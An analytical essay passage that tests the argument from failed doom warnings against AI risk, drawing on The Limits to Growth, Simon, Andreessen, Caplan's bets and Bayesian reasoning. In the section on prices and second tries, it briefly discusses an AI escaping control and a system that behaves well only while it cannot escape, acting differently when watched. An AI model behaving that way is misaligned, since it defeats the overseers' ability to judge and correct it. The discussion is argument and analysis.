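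In World3 a one-off gain of this kind only delayed the limits to growth, because output kept doubling. Andreessen's answer comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" holds that technical advances speed up further advances. If efficiency also keeps doubling, growth in output need not catch up with it. Andreessen proposes to put intelligence and energy in a positive feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". *The Limits to Growth* also used the term "positive feedback loop", for the processes that it warned would carry the world past its limits.

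Simon had expected much slower progress. He wrote that each step backward leads to about 1.0001 steps forward, and that this was enough. He also thought opponents of progress could delay it but not stop it for good, because people everywhere want to improve their lives. Andreessen, by contrast, defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and treats opponents as a serious threat to it.

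Andreessen takes the term "techno-capital machine" from the British philosopher Nick Land, who used it for markets and technology driving each other upwards. Land had described this process, with some relish, as one that would leave humanity behind. Andreessen assures his readers that "it serves us". He gives no reason why Land was wrong, although he and people like Yudkowsky disagree about whether advanced machines would go on serving people.

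*The Limits to Growth* comes up in the manifesto's list of enemies. Andreessen says that society has suffered a six-decade "demoralization campaign" and gives twelve names for it. "Existential risk" is the first and "the limits of growth" the last, with sustainability, technology ethics, the precautionary principle and risk management among those in between. He says that many of the ideas behind the campaign derive from Communism, an odd description of *The Limits to Growth*, which the Volkswagen Foundation funded.

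Andreessen also combines two opposite worries. *The Limits to Growth* argued that technology would achieve too little to keep growth going, while Yudkowsky thinks it will achieve far too much. Simon's evidence that people keep inventing their way out of shortages is a good answer to the first worry but not to the second. It may even strengthen the second, since a reader whom Simon has convinced that invention has no limits should find it easier to believe in a machine that outthinks everyone. Andreessen himself believes in a coming "intelligence takeoff", so he can't reassure anyone by saying that AI will achieve little.

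In place of endnotes he lists more than fifty "patron saints", including Simon, Tupy, Ridley, Land, Kurzweil, Pessimists Archive and the two e/acc accounts. He also names Bertrand Russell, whom Bailey had listed among the failed prophets of doom, and William Nordhaus, cited for his finding that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Nordhaus was an early critic of World3, but he is best known for his work on climate change, where he argues that governments should tax carbon because the market puts no price on the damage.

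Some readers objected to Andreessen's manifesto at once. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected his claim that it was neither political nor utopian. Marcus, in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto*, called himself a techno-optimist too, and wrote that a good future requires recognising risks and working on them, not treating those who point them out as the enemy.

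Andreessen's side has not softened its position since. In February 2025 J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by hand-wringing about safety. That August David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer" story had proved wrong, because no single model had improved itself and left its rivals far behind. Sacks was repeating the track-record argument, but about a forecast that was only a few years old and whose deadline, in most versions, had not yet passed. On the first day of 2026 Andreessen's firm republished its podcast episode about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

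### When there is no price and no second try

Simon's mechanism begins with a price that rises as the danger gets closer. Copper becomes expensive long before it runs out, which makes it profitable to look for more copper or a substitute. Nothing comparable happens if AI systems become dangerous. A more capable system is worth more to its owner, so companies profit from building it, but if it escapes control, most of the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Investors who expected a catastrophe would have no good way to profit from it either, because nobody would be left to pay them. Even for metals, a respondent in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* warns that prices reflect investors' beliefs more than physical scarcity.

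Market pressure does discourage some AI failures. A company whose system deletes customers' files will lose customers, and one that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful. But a court can do no worse to a company than bankrupt it. The owners of a company worth a few hundred billion dollars lose the same amount whether its product causes that much damage or kills everyone, so the threat of losing money gives them no extra reason to prevent the greater harm. Simon wanted people to pay the full cost they impose on others. Applied to AI, that principle might lead to compulsory insurance or strict rules in advance, neither of which seems likely to speed up AI development.

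The later steps have problems too. Simon could accept that many searchers fail, because they fail "at cost to themselves" and others can then try something else, as they can after a failed search for copper. But a failed attempt to control a superintelligence may leave no one to try again, and then it doesn't help that someone would eventually have found the right method.

Andreessen's most interesting addition to Simon's argument is that AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver", could itself supply the ingenuity. If more minds produce more solutions, millions of artificial minds should produce a great many. But Simon's argument depends on whose minds they are. People who look for a substitute for copper have to live with the results, and they mostly want the same things as their customers. The respondent in Cato Unbound joked that a larger population brings more innovators but also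 more evildoers. The concern with AI is that developers might add a huge number of very able minds without knowing which kind they are.

The accelerationists' best reply is that the catastrophe would not come all at once, because developers release systems one after another and weaker systems fail in smaller ways first. Each failure embarrasses somebody or loses them money, engineers fix it, and the next system is safer. On this view trial and error, which Bailey also recommended, works because developers will get thousands of second tries before any system is powerful enough to kill everyone. A company also has a commercial reason to learn to control its systems, since a machine that its owner can't control is a bad product. A pause would have its own dangers, because it would delay cures for diseases and might let governments or rivals who care less about safety take the lead.

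This reply is reasonable and may be right, but it depends on small failures coming before large ones, and on fixes that work on weak systems continuing to work on strong ones. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the second condition, because a system that can't yet escape human control has every reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Its good behaviour therefore reveals little about what it would do once it could escape. The history of metal prices can't settle this, because an ore deposit, unlike an AI system, can't behave differently when it is being watched.

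Andreessen's own argument against delay is harsher. He writes that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if someone slows AI down. Suppose a year's delay caused ten million such deaths, an invented figure. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than one-eighth of a percentage point. So the charge of murder holds only if the risk is tiny or if delay would barely reduce it, and the manifesto doesn't argue for either.

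People can also start working on a solution because of a warning, before prices rise. Freethink's *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism* describes the British chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat and urged other chemists to develop synthetic fertiliser. Critics told him that markets and better farming would prevent the shortage. Crookes was as confident in human inventiveness as Simon was, but he thought that somebody had to tell the inventors what to work on. Simon partly agreed. In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 article for physicists, he wrote that people who warn of real trouble help, but that he knew of no evidence that false warnings do any good on balance.

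### Caplan's bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has taken up Simon's habit of getting opponents to bet on their predictions. In January 2017 he bet Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't destroy the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings after an apocalypse, so Caplan paid him $100 up front. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky has to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation.

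This bet works more like a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation than a wager at even odds. Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives, but the same is true of any bank loan. If a bank offered him a lower rate, he would do better to borrow there, however likely he thought the apocalypse was. Caplan's side has the same flaw, because his other savings would be just as worthless if the world ended. One can therefore infer little from the terms about what either man believes, and anyone trying to infer the risk of extinction from market prices would face the same difficulty.

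In January 2023, ChatGPT earned a D on one of Caplan's economics exams. Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would be able to get As on five out of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Within three months, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan had won every public bet that had come due until then, but he admitted that he would probably lose this one. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades" and that GPT-4 was the wolf.

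Caplan trusted a long record of disappointing predictions about AI and so underestimated how fast it would improve. His mistake doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and accelerationists welcomed GPT-4 too. If Yudkowsky has to pay Caplan in 2030, that will count against anyone who was nearly certain of doom by then, but hardly at all against someone who gave it a 5 per cent chance.

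## What is the argument from failed warnings, and where can it break?

According to the track-record argument, past warnings of doom failed, so the warning about AI deserves little belief. Bryan Caplan reasoned in much the same way about AI enthusiasts' predictions, and he lost a bet when GPT-4 did better than he expected. One lost bet doesn't discredit a way of reasoning, but sceptics seldom state the argument in full, and they draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude that the catastrophe won't happen, and others only that nobody should take an expert's word for it.

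### Three versions

The simplest version is induction, which expects the future to resemble the past:

1. People have warned of many catastrophes.
2. Nearly all of those catastrophes failed to arrive.
3. The warning about AI resembles the earlier warnings in the ways that matter.
4. So the AI catastrophe will probably fail to arrive too.

Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares the AI warning to a large sample of failed ones, a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected the world to end. But most of the entries come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and a date taken from scripture resembles an argument about machines only in its conclusion. Butterick draws this distinction when he separates prophets from people who argue step by step. Other examples exaggerate the original fear. In December 2024 the venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a *New York Times* conference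 that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Some Victorian doctors did worry about trains, but their much smaller fear was that train travel drove passengers mad.

A second version concerns the people who warn:

1. Most people can't judge the danger from AI themselves, so they rely on experts.
2. Experts who gave similar warnings in the past were wrong.
3. The experts who warn about AI are no more reliable.
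4. So their word gives other people little reason to believe in the danger.

A blogger complains in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that when people who warn of AI doom miss a date, they "just move the timeline" and stay as sure as ever. The blogger's example is *AI 2027*, whose writers have since pushed their dates back. Yudkowsky's own forecast is a better example. In a draft of a book chapter, he recalled once thinking there was a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. By the time he wrote the draft, he thought the statement was "complete gibberish".

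A forecaster who moves a date because of new evidence is doing the job properly. The complaint about moved dates is stronger if no evidence could make the forecaster less sure that disaster will come eventually. But sceptics can't then say both that nothing could refute the prediction and that it has failed.

The last version explains the warnings away:

1. Some people enjoy fear, and others gain money, readers or standing by spreading it.
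2. These motives would produce warnings about AI whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. Something that would happen either way is no evidence of danger.
4. So the warnings are no evidence of danger.

Only induction concludes anything about AI itself. The other two versions, even if every premise is true, conclude that the warnings are worth little.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 2 per cent is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To take account of a warning, one multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the warning would be if the danger were real with how probable it would be if it were not:

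*odds after the warning = odds before it × P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)*

Suppose someone who has heard no warnings gives AI a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that experts are three times as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it is not. Hearing a warning then triples the odds from 1:49 to 3:49, which raises the probability to about 5.8 per cent.

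If experts are just as likely to warn when there is no danger as when there is, the ratio is one and the belief stays at 2 per cent rather than falling to zero. A warning would lower the belief only if experts were less likely to warn when there is a danger than when there is none. If they were a third as likely, the belief would fall to about 0.7 per cent, and their warnings would be useful as evidence of safety.

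In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. Experts warn about 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, so the first rate is again three times the second.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts warn | 12 | 196 | 5.8% |
| Experts don't warn | 8 | 784 | 1.0% |
| All technologies | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

In this imaginary world 94 per cent of warnings are false. A sceptic could list many of them, and would usually be right to infer from them that the next warning will be false too. Yet a technology that experts warn about is nearly six times as likely to be dangerous as one they don't mention, so it may still be a mistake to ignore the next warning. That depends partly on how much harm a false alarm does.

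Several warnings count for more than one only if the experts reached their views separately. Three independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the belief from 2 to about 36 per cent. If two of them were repeating the third, the belief would rise only to 5.8 per cent, the same as with one expert. The argument from motives is strongest here, because a shared mood or employer can lead hundreds of people to sign a warning that reflects only one opinion.

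### What remains when the experts are discredited

If a sceptic proves that the experts' warnings are worthless, the estimate in the example should fall from 5.8 per cent back to 2 per cent, but no lower. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger who takes AI risk seriously, makes this point in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with an invented pundit called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Someone who raised their own estimate because they trusted her should return to their original number once she has discredited herself.

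How quickly they should do so depends on how high a probability she gave. Suppose a listener thinks the chance is practically zero, hears Penny say 90 per cent, and settles on 45 because they trust her judgement as much as their own. After three uneventful terms, their estimate should fall to 0.09 per cent. But if Penny says 2 per cent and a friend says practically zero, a listener who trusted both equally at first should favour the friend by only about 51 to 49 after the same three terms.

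The original 2 per cent is based on everything else the listener knows. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, for instance, that engineers train AI systems without being sure what goals the systems acquire. Readers can check that argument without trusting either man. They need to trust whoever reports an experiment, but other researchers can repeat the experiment. For someone who has only seen headlines, nearly all the evidence is testimony, so discrediting the experts should change that person's mind much more than the mind of someone who has studied the arguments.

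In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the arguments for AI doom directly. (Barnett is the researcher who made the exam bet with Caplan.) They treat *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and question how much evidence it offers. If it offers very little, a reader who had relied on the book has a reason to go below 2 per cent, which a list of Ehrlich's mistakes can't provide. Barnett and his colleagues have an interest in the matter, since they say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. That interest doesn't refute their criticism, just as a warner's love of attention doesn't refute the warning.

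### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024 Alexander wrote an essay about a social media thread that recounted old fears of coffee and suggested that fears of AI were just as silly. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and said he couldn't understand how intelligent people found it convincing. He parodied it by arguing that somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't a kind of fish, so AI is also a kind of fish. According to the blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has also compared fears of AI to old fears of coffee.

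Alexander then looked for a sound argument that the coffee thread might have meant. It could have been that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. It could have been that the world never ends, but those warnings were about a great many deaths rather than the death of everyone, and disasters on that scale have happened. He named the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. In the comments, a reader described a friend who would reply that nobody predicted any of these long in advance. That is a fair objection for the Black Death and AIDS, but Stanley Baldwin and many others did foresee something like the Second World War.

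One example of a false alarm could also serve as an existence proof that people who warn of danger are sometimes wrong. Alexander replied that this refutes only someone who claims to be completely certain, and few people do. Someone who doubts they will win the lottery needn't doubt it less after hearing that somebody once won.

He took more seriously the idea that the coffee example is meant to remind readers of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But other examples, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, would remind them of dangers that people ignored for too long. He wrote that anyone who uses the panics as a guide first has to show that they are more common than the ignored dangers. He thought this was somewhere between never yet done and impossible in principle, and he admitted that requiring it would rule out more than 90 per cent of public argument.

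The count he asked for wouldn't settle the matter anyway. In the imaginary world above, panics outnumber ignored dangers by 196 to 8, and a warning still triples the odds of danger. A warning's value as evidence depends on how often experts warn about dangerous things compared with harmless ones. To work that out, one also has to count the harmless things that nobody worried about, which no list of panics includes.

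Finally, Alexander considered whether the coffee example might be a small piece of evidence among many, like the fact that Russia has good tanks in an argument about who will win its war with Ukraine. He decided this depends on how the speaker found the example. Someone who goes looking for a false alarm is bound to find one, so listeners learn almost nothing from it. They would learn a little if the speaker had picked a past worry at random and it had turned out to be false.

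Coffee was an odd example of a failed warning, because one of the old fears was that coffee houses would lead to revolution. Alexander pointed out in a footnote that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in a similar way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against declaring superintelligence impossible. But a hostile reader could summarise it as "one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too", and he wasn't sure how that was better than the halibut argument. Russell's story is better as an answer to someone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible,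 because one counterexample shows that eminent scientists can be wrong about what is impossible. The coffee story would be equally good against someone who thought that respectable people never raised false alarms.

### Replies to Alexander

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One suggested that the coffee thread relies on a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the people warning of them would gain from being believed. Another thought the thread was an attack on experts. A third replied that an attack on experts would have quoted experts, whereas the thread blamed kings, queens and sellers of alcohol. The first two suggestions improve on the coffee thread, but neither is a reason to think AI is safe.

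In the video *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Collins and Collins compare accurate predictions of doom with inaccurate ones to explain why fears of AI may be misplaced. This is a better method than listing failures, because it can show how the accurate predictions differ from the inaccurate ones. One feature they discuss is whether a warning comes with something people can do about it. That may help in deciding which warnings are useful, but it is a poor test of which are true, since a disease, for example, can be real before anyone knows how to treat it. In any case, people who warn about AI do propose that companies stop building more powerful systems.

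Without disputing Alexander's logic, algon33 defends the old doomsayers, including those who feared that television would stop people reading and that machines would put textile workers out of work. If enough of those fears were justified, past warnings don't form a record of failure to argue from. But a hand-picked list of successes, like a hand-picked list of failures, doesn't show how often warnings come true.

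Alexander himself later questioned what should count as a failed warning. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* he imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says nobody knows whether 100 milligrams is safe, and the patient takes it without harm. After the same thing happens at 250 and 500, the patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be dangerous, and that wasn't proved false when the patient came to no harm. Alexander thought opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on testing the largest AI models, were making the patient's mistake when they pointed out that earlier, smaller models had proved safe.

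His comparison works because every drug is poisonous at some dose. He thinks AI is similar, and would be surprised if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. Many sceptics could agree with that and still deny that any amount of progress will produce a machine that kills everyone. For them, each harmless new model is a little evidence that they are right, just as each quiet term is evidence against Penny Panic. The doctor's story is a good reply to someone who accepts that there is a dangerous level but thinks it is far away.

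### Where a belief comes from

In a Herman Melville story, a salesman calls on people during thunderstorms and frightens them into buying lightning rods. One of Alexander's readers cited it as a typical case of a threat that deserves suspicion. The salesman has a motive to frighten people, but lightning does strike houses, and his motive doesn't change the risk. To estimate that risk, a householder has to look at records of lightning.

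Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The argument from motives commits this fallacy if it concludes that there is no danger, but not if it concludes only that the warnings are no evidence. Even that modest conclusion holds only if motives completely explain the warnings. If experts have mixed motives but are still one and a half times as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it isn't, their warning raises the probability of danger from 2 per cent to about 3.

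Psychology can also explain why people disbelieve warnings. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes people who refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised and costs far less than it is worth. He quotes research from 1962 suggesting that people on flood plains worry about no flood worse than those they have recently experienced. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so the same habit would make people underrate it. Sceptics who say that humans are prone to see doom everywhere would have to show that this tendency is stronger than the tendency to underrate disasters they haven't experienced. Yudkowsky advised looking for factual errors first. If there are none, he thought, the psychology of the person making the claim doesn't matter.

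### What a chosen list can still do

A sceptic who admits to having picked the examples can still use them to show that a false warning can come with good credentials and a plausible argument. Ehrlich was a respected biologist, the MIT team had a computer model, and many intelligent people found both convincing. To the extent that they were wrong, these few cases are enough to make the point, even if they aren't typical. People who warn about AI therefore have to offer more than good credentials and a plausible argument.

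Suppose a reader who puts the chance of AI doom at 2 per cent finds a case for it so good that it seems ten times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. The reader's estimate would rise to 17 per cent. If the reader then learns how persuasive *The Population Bomb* once seemed and lowers the ten to three, the estimate drops to 5.8 per cent. Even a hand-picked list of failed warnings can therefore remove most of the effect of a persuasive book, though it can't lower the estimate below the original 2 per cent.

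In Palladium, Landau-Taylor similarly tells readers to hold out for a full argument with no step missing, including the step from a possible apocalypse to an imminent one. He grants that the failure of activists' vivid predictions may have little bearing on the more careful case behind them. His standard is sensible for deciding whether to believe that doom is coming, but less suitable for deciding what to do, because people take precautions against many things they don't expect to happen. For example, regulators make a drug company show that its product is reasonably safe before selling it, and nobody has to prove first that the drug is deadly.

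People who reject the track-record argument attack it in different places:

| Reply | What it denies |
|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* set no date that has passed, or later data support it | That this warning failed |
| The danger was real, but people acted on the warning | That a disaster that didn't happen was never a threat |
| Many other warnings came true | That the failures are typical |
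| Nobody would be left to record an extinction | That humanity's survival so far counts against warnings of extinction |
| AI belongs with a different set of past cases | That the warning about AI resembles the earlier ones |
| The case for AI risk doesn't share World3's faults | That the people who warn about AI are no more reliable |
| A belief can have a bad origin and still be true | That explaining a warning refutes it |

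Most of these replies don't answer the sceptic who only wants a higher standard of proof, because a few real failures are enough to justify that demand and Ehrlich alone made several failed predictions. The reply about World3's faults could meet the demand, but only by comparing the assumptions behind the AI warning with the faulty assumptions made by Ehrlich and the MIT team.

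## Did the report predict disasters by dates that have passed?

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* quote dates, now past, by which the world should have run out of gold, oil, copper and other minerals. Those dates come from a table of mineral reserves in the second chapter, not from World3, which the report doesn't describe until the third. Defenders often say that the critics misread the report, and they are right about these dates and about much of what critics have added since. The table itself is harder to defend, because some of its figures turned out badly wrong even with a generous allowance for new discoveries.

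### The table of reserves

The table lists nineteen metals and fuels, with figures mainly from the US Bureau of Mines. For each one, Meadows and colleagues divided the known reserve by a year's world use. This gives the static index, the number of years the reserve would last if use never changed. A known reserve is only what companies have found and can extract at a profit, so it is usually far smaller than the amount in the ground.

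Because use was growing, the authors thought the static index was misleading. They added an exponential index, which assumes that use keeps growing at its current rate:

*y = ln(1 + rs) / r*

Here *y* is the number of years until the reserve runs out, *s* is the static index, *r* is the yearly growth in use as a decimal, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the world uses one unit a year at the start, the reserve contains *s* units. If use grows continuously at rate *r*, the world uses a total of (*e*^(*ry*) − 1)/*r* units in *y* years. Setting this total equal to *s* and solving for *y* gives the formula.

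Gold had a static index of 11 years, and its use was growing at 4.1 per cent a year. So *rs* is 0.451, the logarithm of 1.451 is about 0.372, and dividing by 0.041 gives 9 years. *The Limits to Growth* also gives figures for five times the known reserve, to allow for discoveries. For gold, *s* becomes 55 and the result is 29 years. Petroleum, with a static index of 31 years and growth of 3.9 per cent, would last 20 years, or 50 with five times the reserve. Five times as much oil lasts only two and a half times as long because consumption grows every year.

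Critics usually count from 1972, which turns the table's figures into these dates:

| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1983 | 1981 | 2001 |
| Mercury | 1985 | 1985 | 2013 |
| Silver | 1988 | 1985 | 2014 |
| Tin | 1989 | 1987 | 2033 |
| Zinc | 1995 | 1990 | 2022 |
| Lead | 1998 | 1993 | 2036 |
| Petroleum | 2003 | 1992 | 2022 |
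| Copper | 2008 | 1993 | 2020 |
| Natural gas | 2010 | 1994 | 2021 |
| Chromium | 2392 | 2067 | 2126 |

By 2026, fifteen of the nineteen resources had passed the date when their reserves would run out if use kept growing. Seven of them had passed even the date calculated with five times the reserves, and the world still had all seven.

### Were these predictions?

Right after the table, Meadows and colleagues wrote that real availability would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index could express. They illustrated this by modeling a metal like chromium, taking into account ore quality, mining costs, new technology and substitutes. In the model, the price stays low at first because better mining methods make up for poorer ore. Then costs rise faster than technology can reduce them, and people use less of the metal or switch to others. The supply lasts 125 years, which is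 longer than the exponential index's 95 years but much shorter than the static index's 400. Doubling the reserve extends the supply by only 20 years.

World3 doesn't use the table, and it couldn't show gold or oil running out in a particular year because it represents resources as a single stock.

Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence and the author of *The Limits to Growth Revisited*, takes this defence furthest. In *Cassandra's curse*, Bardi (2011) says that none of the dates was a prediction and that nothing in the original book suggested reading them as such. He is right that the dates were conditional, but the book's wording was less careful than he implies. *The Limits to Growth* says that the exponential index gives "the probable lifetime of each resource", assuming that use keeps growing at the current rate, and that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at that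 rate, or 48 with five times the reserve. Readers therefore had some reason to take 21 to 48 years as a rough estimate for copper.

The condition about growth doesn't make the table correct either. In a 2012 Reason article, *The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, Ronald Bailey pointed to the figures for constant use, which put the end of known oil reserves 31 years away and of known copper reserves 36 years away. The world went on to use more of both than those figures assumed, and ran out of neither. So part of the mistake must be treating known reserves as all there was. The authors knew there was more, which is why they included the column with five times the known reserves.

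That column failed for different reasons for oil and gold. The known oil reserve was 455 billion barrels, and the static index implies that the world was using about 15 billion a year. If use had grown by 3.9 per cent a year, it would have passed 100 billion a year by 2022, and the world would have used up five times the known reserve, or 2,275 billion barrels. Use reached only about 36 billion barrels a year, and by the usual industry figures the world extracted roughly 1,300 billion over the half-century. So even if the industry had found only five times the known reserve, nearly 1,000 billion barrels would have remained in 2022.

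The oil industry found more than that. Known reserves in the early 2020s were around 1,700 billion barrels, although part of that total relies on governments' reports about their own oil fields. In *Limits Revisited*, Jackson and Webster (2016) describe how fracking, deep-water drilling and the Canadian tar sands opened up oil that companies couldn't previously reach. They add that this oil takes more energy and money to extract, which is how *The Limits to Growth* predicted depletion would proceed.

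The table's assumption about gold use was close. The known reserve was about 11,000 tonnes, so five times as much was 55,000, and mines produced a little over 50,000 tonnes between 1972 and 2001. But the supply of gold was several times larger than even that generous 55,000. By about 2022, after another two decades of mining, the US Geological Survey still counted 54,000 tonnes of known reserves in the ground. Lead shows even more plainly why a known reserve is a poor estimate of what is left. Its known reserve was 91 million tonnes in the table and 90 million fifty years later, although people had been mining it the whole time.

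The chapter does contain one clearly intended forecast. It says that, given the projected growth in use, the great majority of important non-renewable resources will be "extremely costly" in a hundred years. According to the report, this would hold whatever anyone assumed about discoveries, technology, substitutes or recycling, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. As early evidence it cites price rises of 500 per cent in twenty years for mercury and 300 per cent in thirty years for lead. The forecast isn't due until about 2072. The real prices of the metals in Simon's bet have shown no lasting rise so far, which counts against the forecast, though The Limits to Growth predicted that prices would stay low for a long time and then rise quickly.

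The book's claim about land would be a better example for sceptics than its dates for gold and oil. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025), an essay by the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes the book's warning of "desperate land shortages" by 2000. That date was in the text, so nobody had to work it out from a table. The warning was also conditional, because it assumed that each person would keep needing as much farmland as in 1970. Farmers instead grew more on each hectare, and the shortage didn't come. The authors had considered higher yields, but thought that each doubling would cost more than the last and delay the shortage only briefly.

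### How the dates spread

The press began shortening the report's time horizon before the book was published. In August 1971 the Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* got hold of a draft and ran the headline "Disaster threatens the world". According to Human Progress, it told readers to expect a huge catastrophe "within a few decades" if the world carried on as it was. Other journalists kept closer to the report's hundred years. One American press story ran under the headline "Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away", which *Creative Computing* reprinted in 1976.

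In April 1972 three economists, Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross, reviewed the book in the *New York Times*. They said that all its simulations ended in collapse and that it predicted the depletion of key resources by 1990. Jackson and Webster call both statements incorrect. The first is clearly wrong, because some of the runs stabilise. The second has more basis, because the table's dates for gold, mercury, silver, tin and zinc all fall in or before 1990 if use keeps growing, but the reviewers left out the conditions.

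The oil crises of the 1970s then made the book look prophetic, which Bardi thinks hurt it later. He argues that by the late 1980s people remembered only that the book had predicted some sort of catastrophe, and many assumed the oil crisis was that catastrophe. When oil became cheap again, they took this as proof that the authors had been wrong. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no survey or other direct evidence of what people believed.

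Bardi traces the dates mainly to Bailey's 1989 article in *Forbes*. Bailey wrote that the book had predicted when the world would run out of eight resources, starting with gold in 1981 and ending with copper, lead and natural gas in 1993. He had evidently added the book's exponential indices to 1972, although that method gives 1994 for natural gas. His date for mercury, 1985, also repeats an error in the book, which printed 13 years where its own formula gives 11. Bailey later quoted Bardi's complaint about the list and replied, "Yes, I did."

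By 1992 the dates had appeared in an academic journal. In *Lethal Model 2*, the economist William Nordhaus (1992) criticized the book's sequel and recalled that the 1972 book had convinced many people that unrestrained growth was already over. One of the commentators on his paper, Robert Stavins of Harvard, remarked that by the original estimates the world should already have exhausted its gold, silver, mercury, zinc and lead. Bardi says that Stavins took his list from Bailey. But Stavins included silver, which is missing from Bailey's list, and expected natural gas to last up to eight more years, while Bailey had it running out by 1993. Stavins may have used the table or some other critic instead, so Bardi seems too sure that the story had a single source.

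As people repeated the story, it became less accurate. In 1992 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the authors had expected modern society to perish by the 1980s. In 2000 two writers in *Foreign Affairs*, quoted in Greenpeace's *Limits to Growth 50 Years Later*, said the book had claimed that the world had only 550 billion barrels of oil, which would run out by 1990. Both numbers differ from the table's, so the two writers probably didn't check it. Bailey (2004) told a US House committee that the book had predicted zinc, gold, tin, copper, oil and natural gas would all run out in 1992, though the table's dates for them range from 1981 to 1994. He did say that this applied to known supplies and assumed exponential growth.

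Lomborg, in *Economic Growth and Its Critics*, leaves out both conditions. He says *The Limits to Growth* predicted that the world would run out of twelve resources before 2013. His twelve are exactly those with an exponential index of 40 years or less. The Patriot Post (2012) repeats the list and adds that the report said these resources would be gone "long before now". The Wilson Quarterly's summary of Lomborg's case, *The Limits to Constraint*, instead describes the prediction as a collapse of the whole world economy around 2010.

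The most popular version of the claim is that the book predicted resource depletion and social collapse by the end of 2000. Jackson and Webster call this a misconception typical of the 1990s. Jackson belongs to the Club of Rome, and they wrote for a British parliamentary group on the limits to growth, so they are hardly neutral, but the book supports them on this point. The table does not cover social collapse. Jackson and Webster read the graphs as showing that industry in the standard run begins to decline only in about 2015, and population in about 2030.

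Philanthropy Roundtable's *Running Out of Evidence* is hostile to the book but states the dates fairly. It says only that the book "suggested" known reserves would run out by those dates "at exponential growth rates", and it places the catastrophic collapse in the following century. Other sceptics would lose little by doing the same, since it would still be true that several known reserves should have run out and did not.

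Donella Meadows replied to the critics in a 1995 column, reposted as Meadows (2012). The journalist Gregg Easterbrook had written that the book projected petroleum would run out by the 1990s. She answered that even its pessimistic scenarios showed no such thing, and told readers they could look it up. She was right about the scenarios, but a reader who looked up petroleum in the table would have found the number 20, which she didn't mention. She had once asked Easterbrook how to stop the story. He explained that journalists looked things up in a database of old articles, so each repetition made the story stronger, and she could only wait for the next one and publish a correction.

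### Scenarios and the book's jacket

Meadows described the runs of World3 as scenarios, or "if, then" statements. Unlike a prediction, a scenario describes only what would happen under certain conditions, so it is neither confirmed nor refuted if those conditions don't occur. The Limits to Growth called its graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". It said that forecasting the world's population in 1993 to within a few per cent would need a much more complicated model, and that World3 couldn't forecast total food production in 2015.

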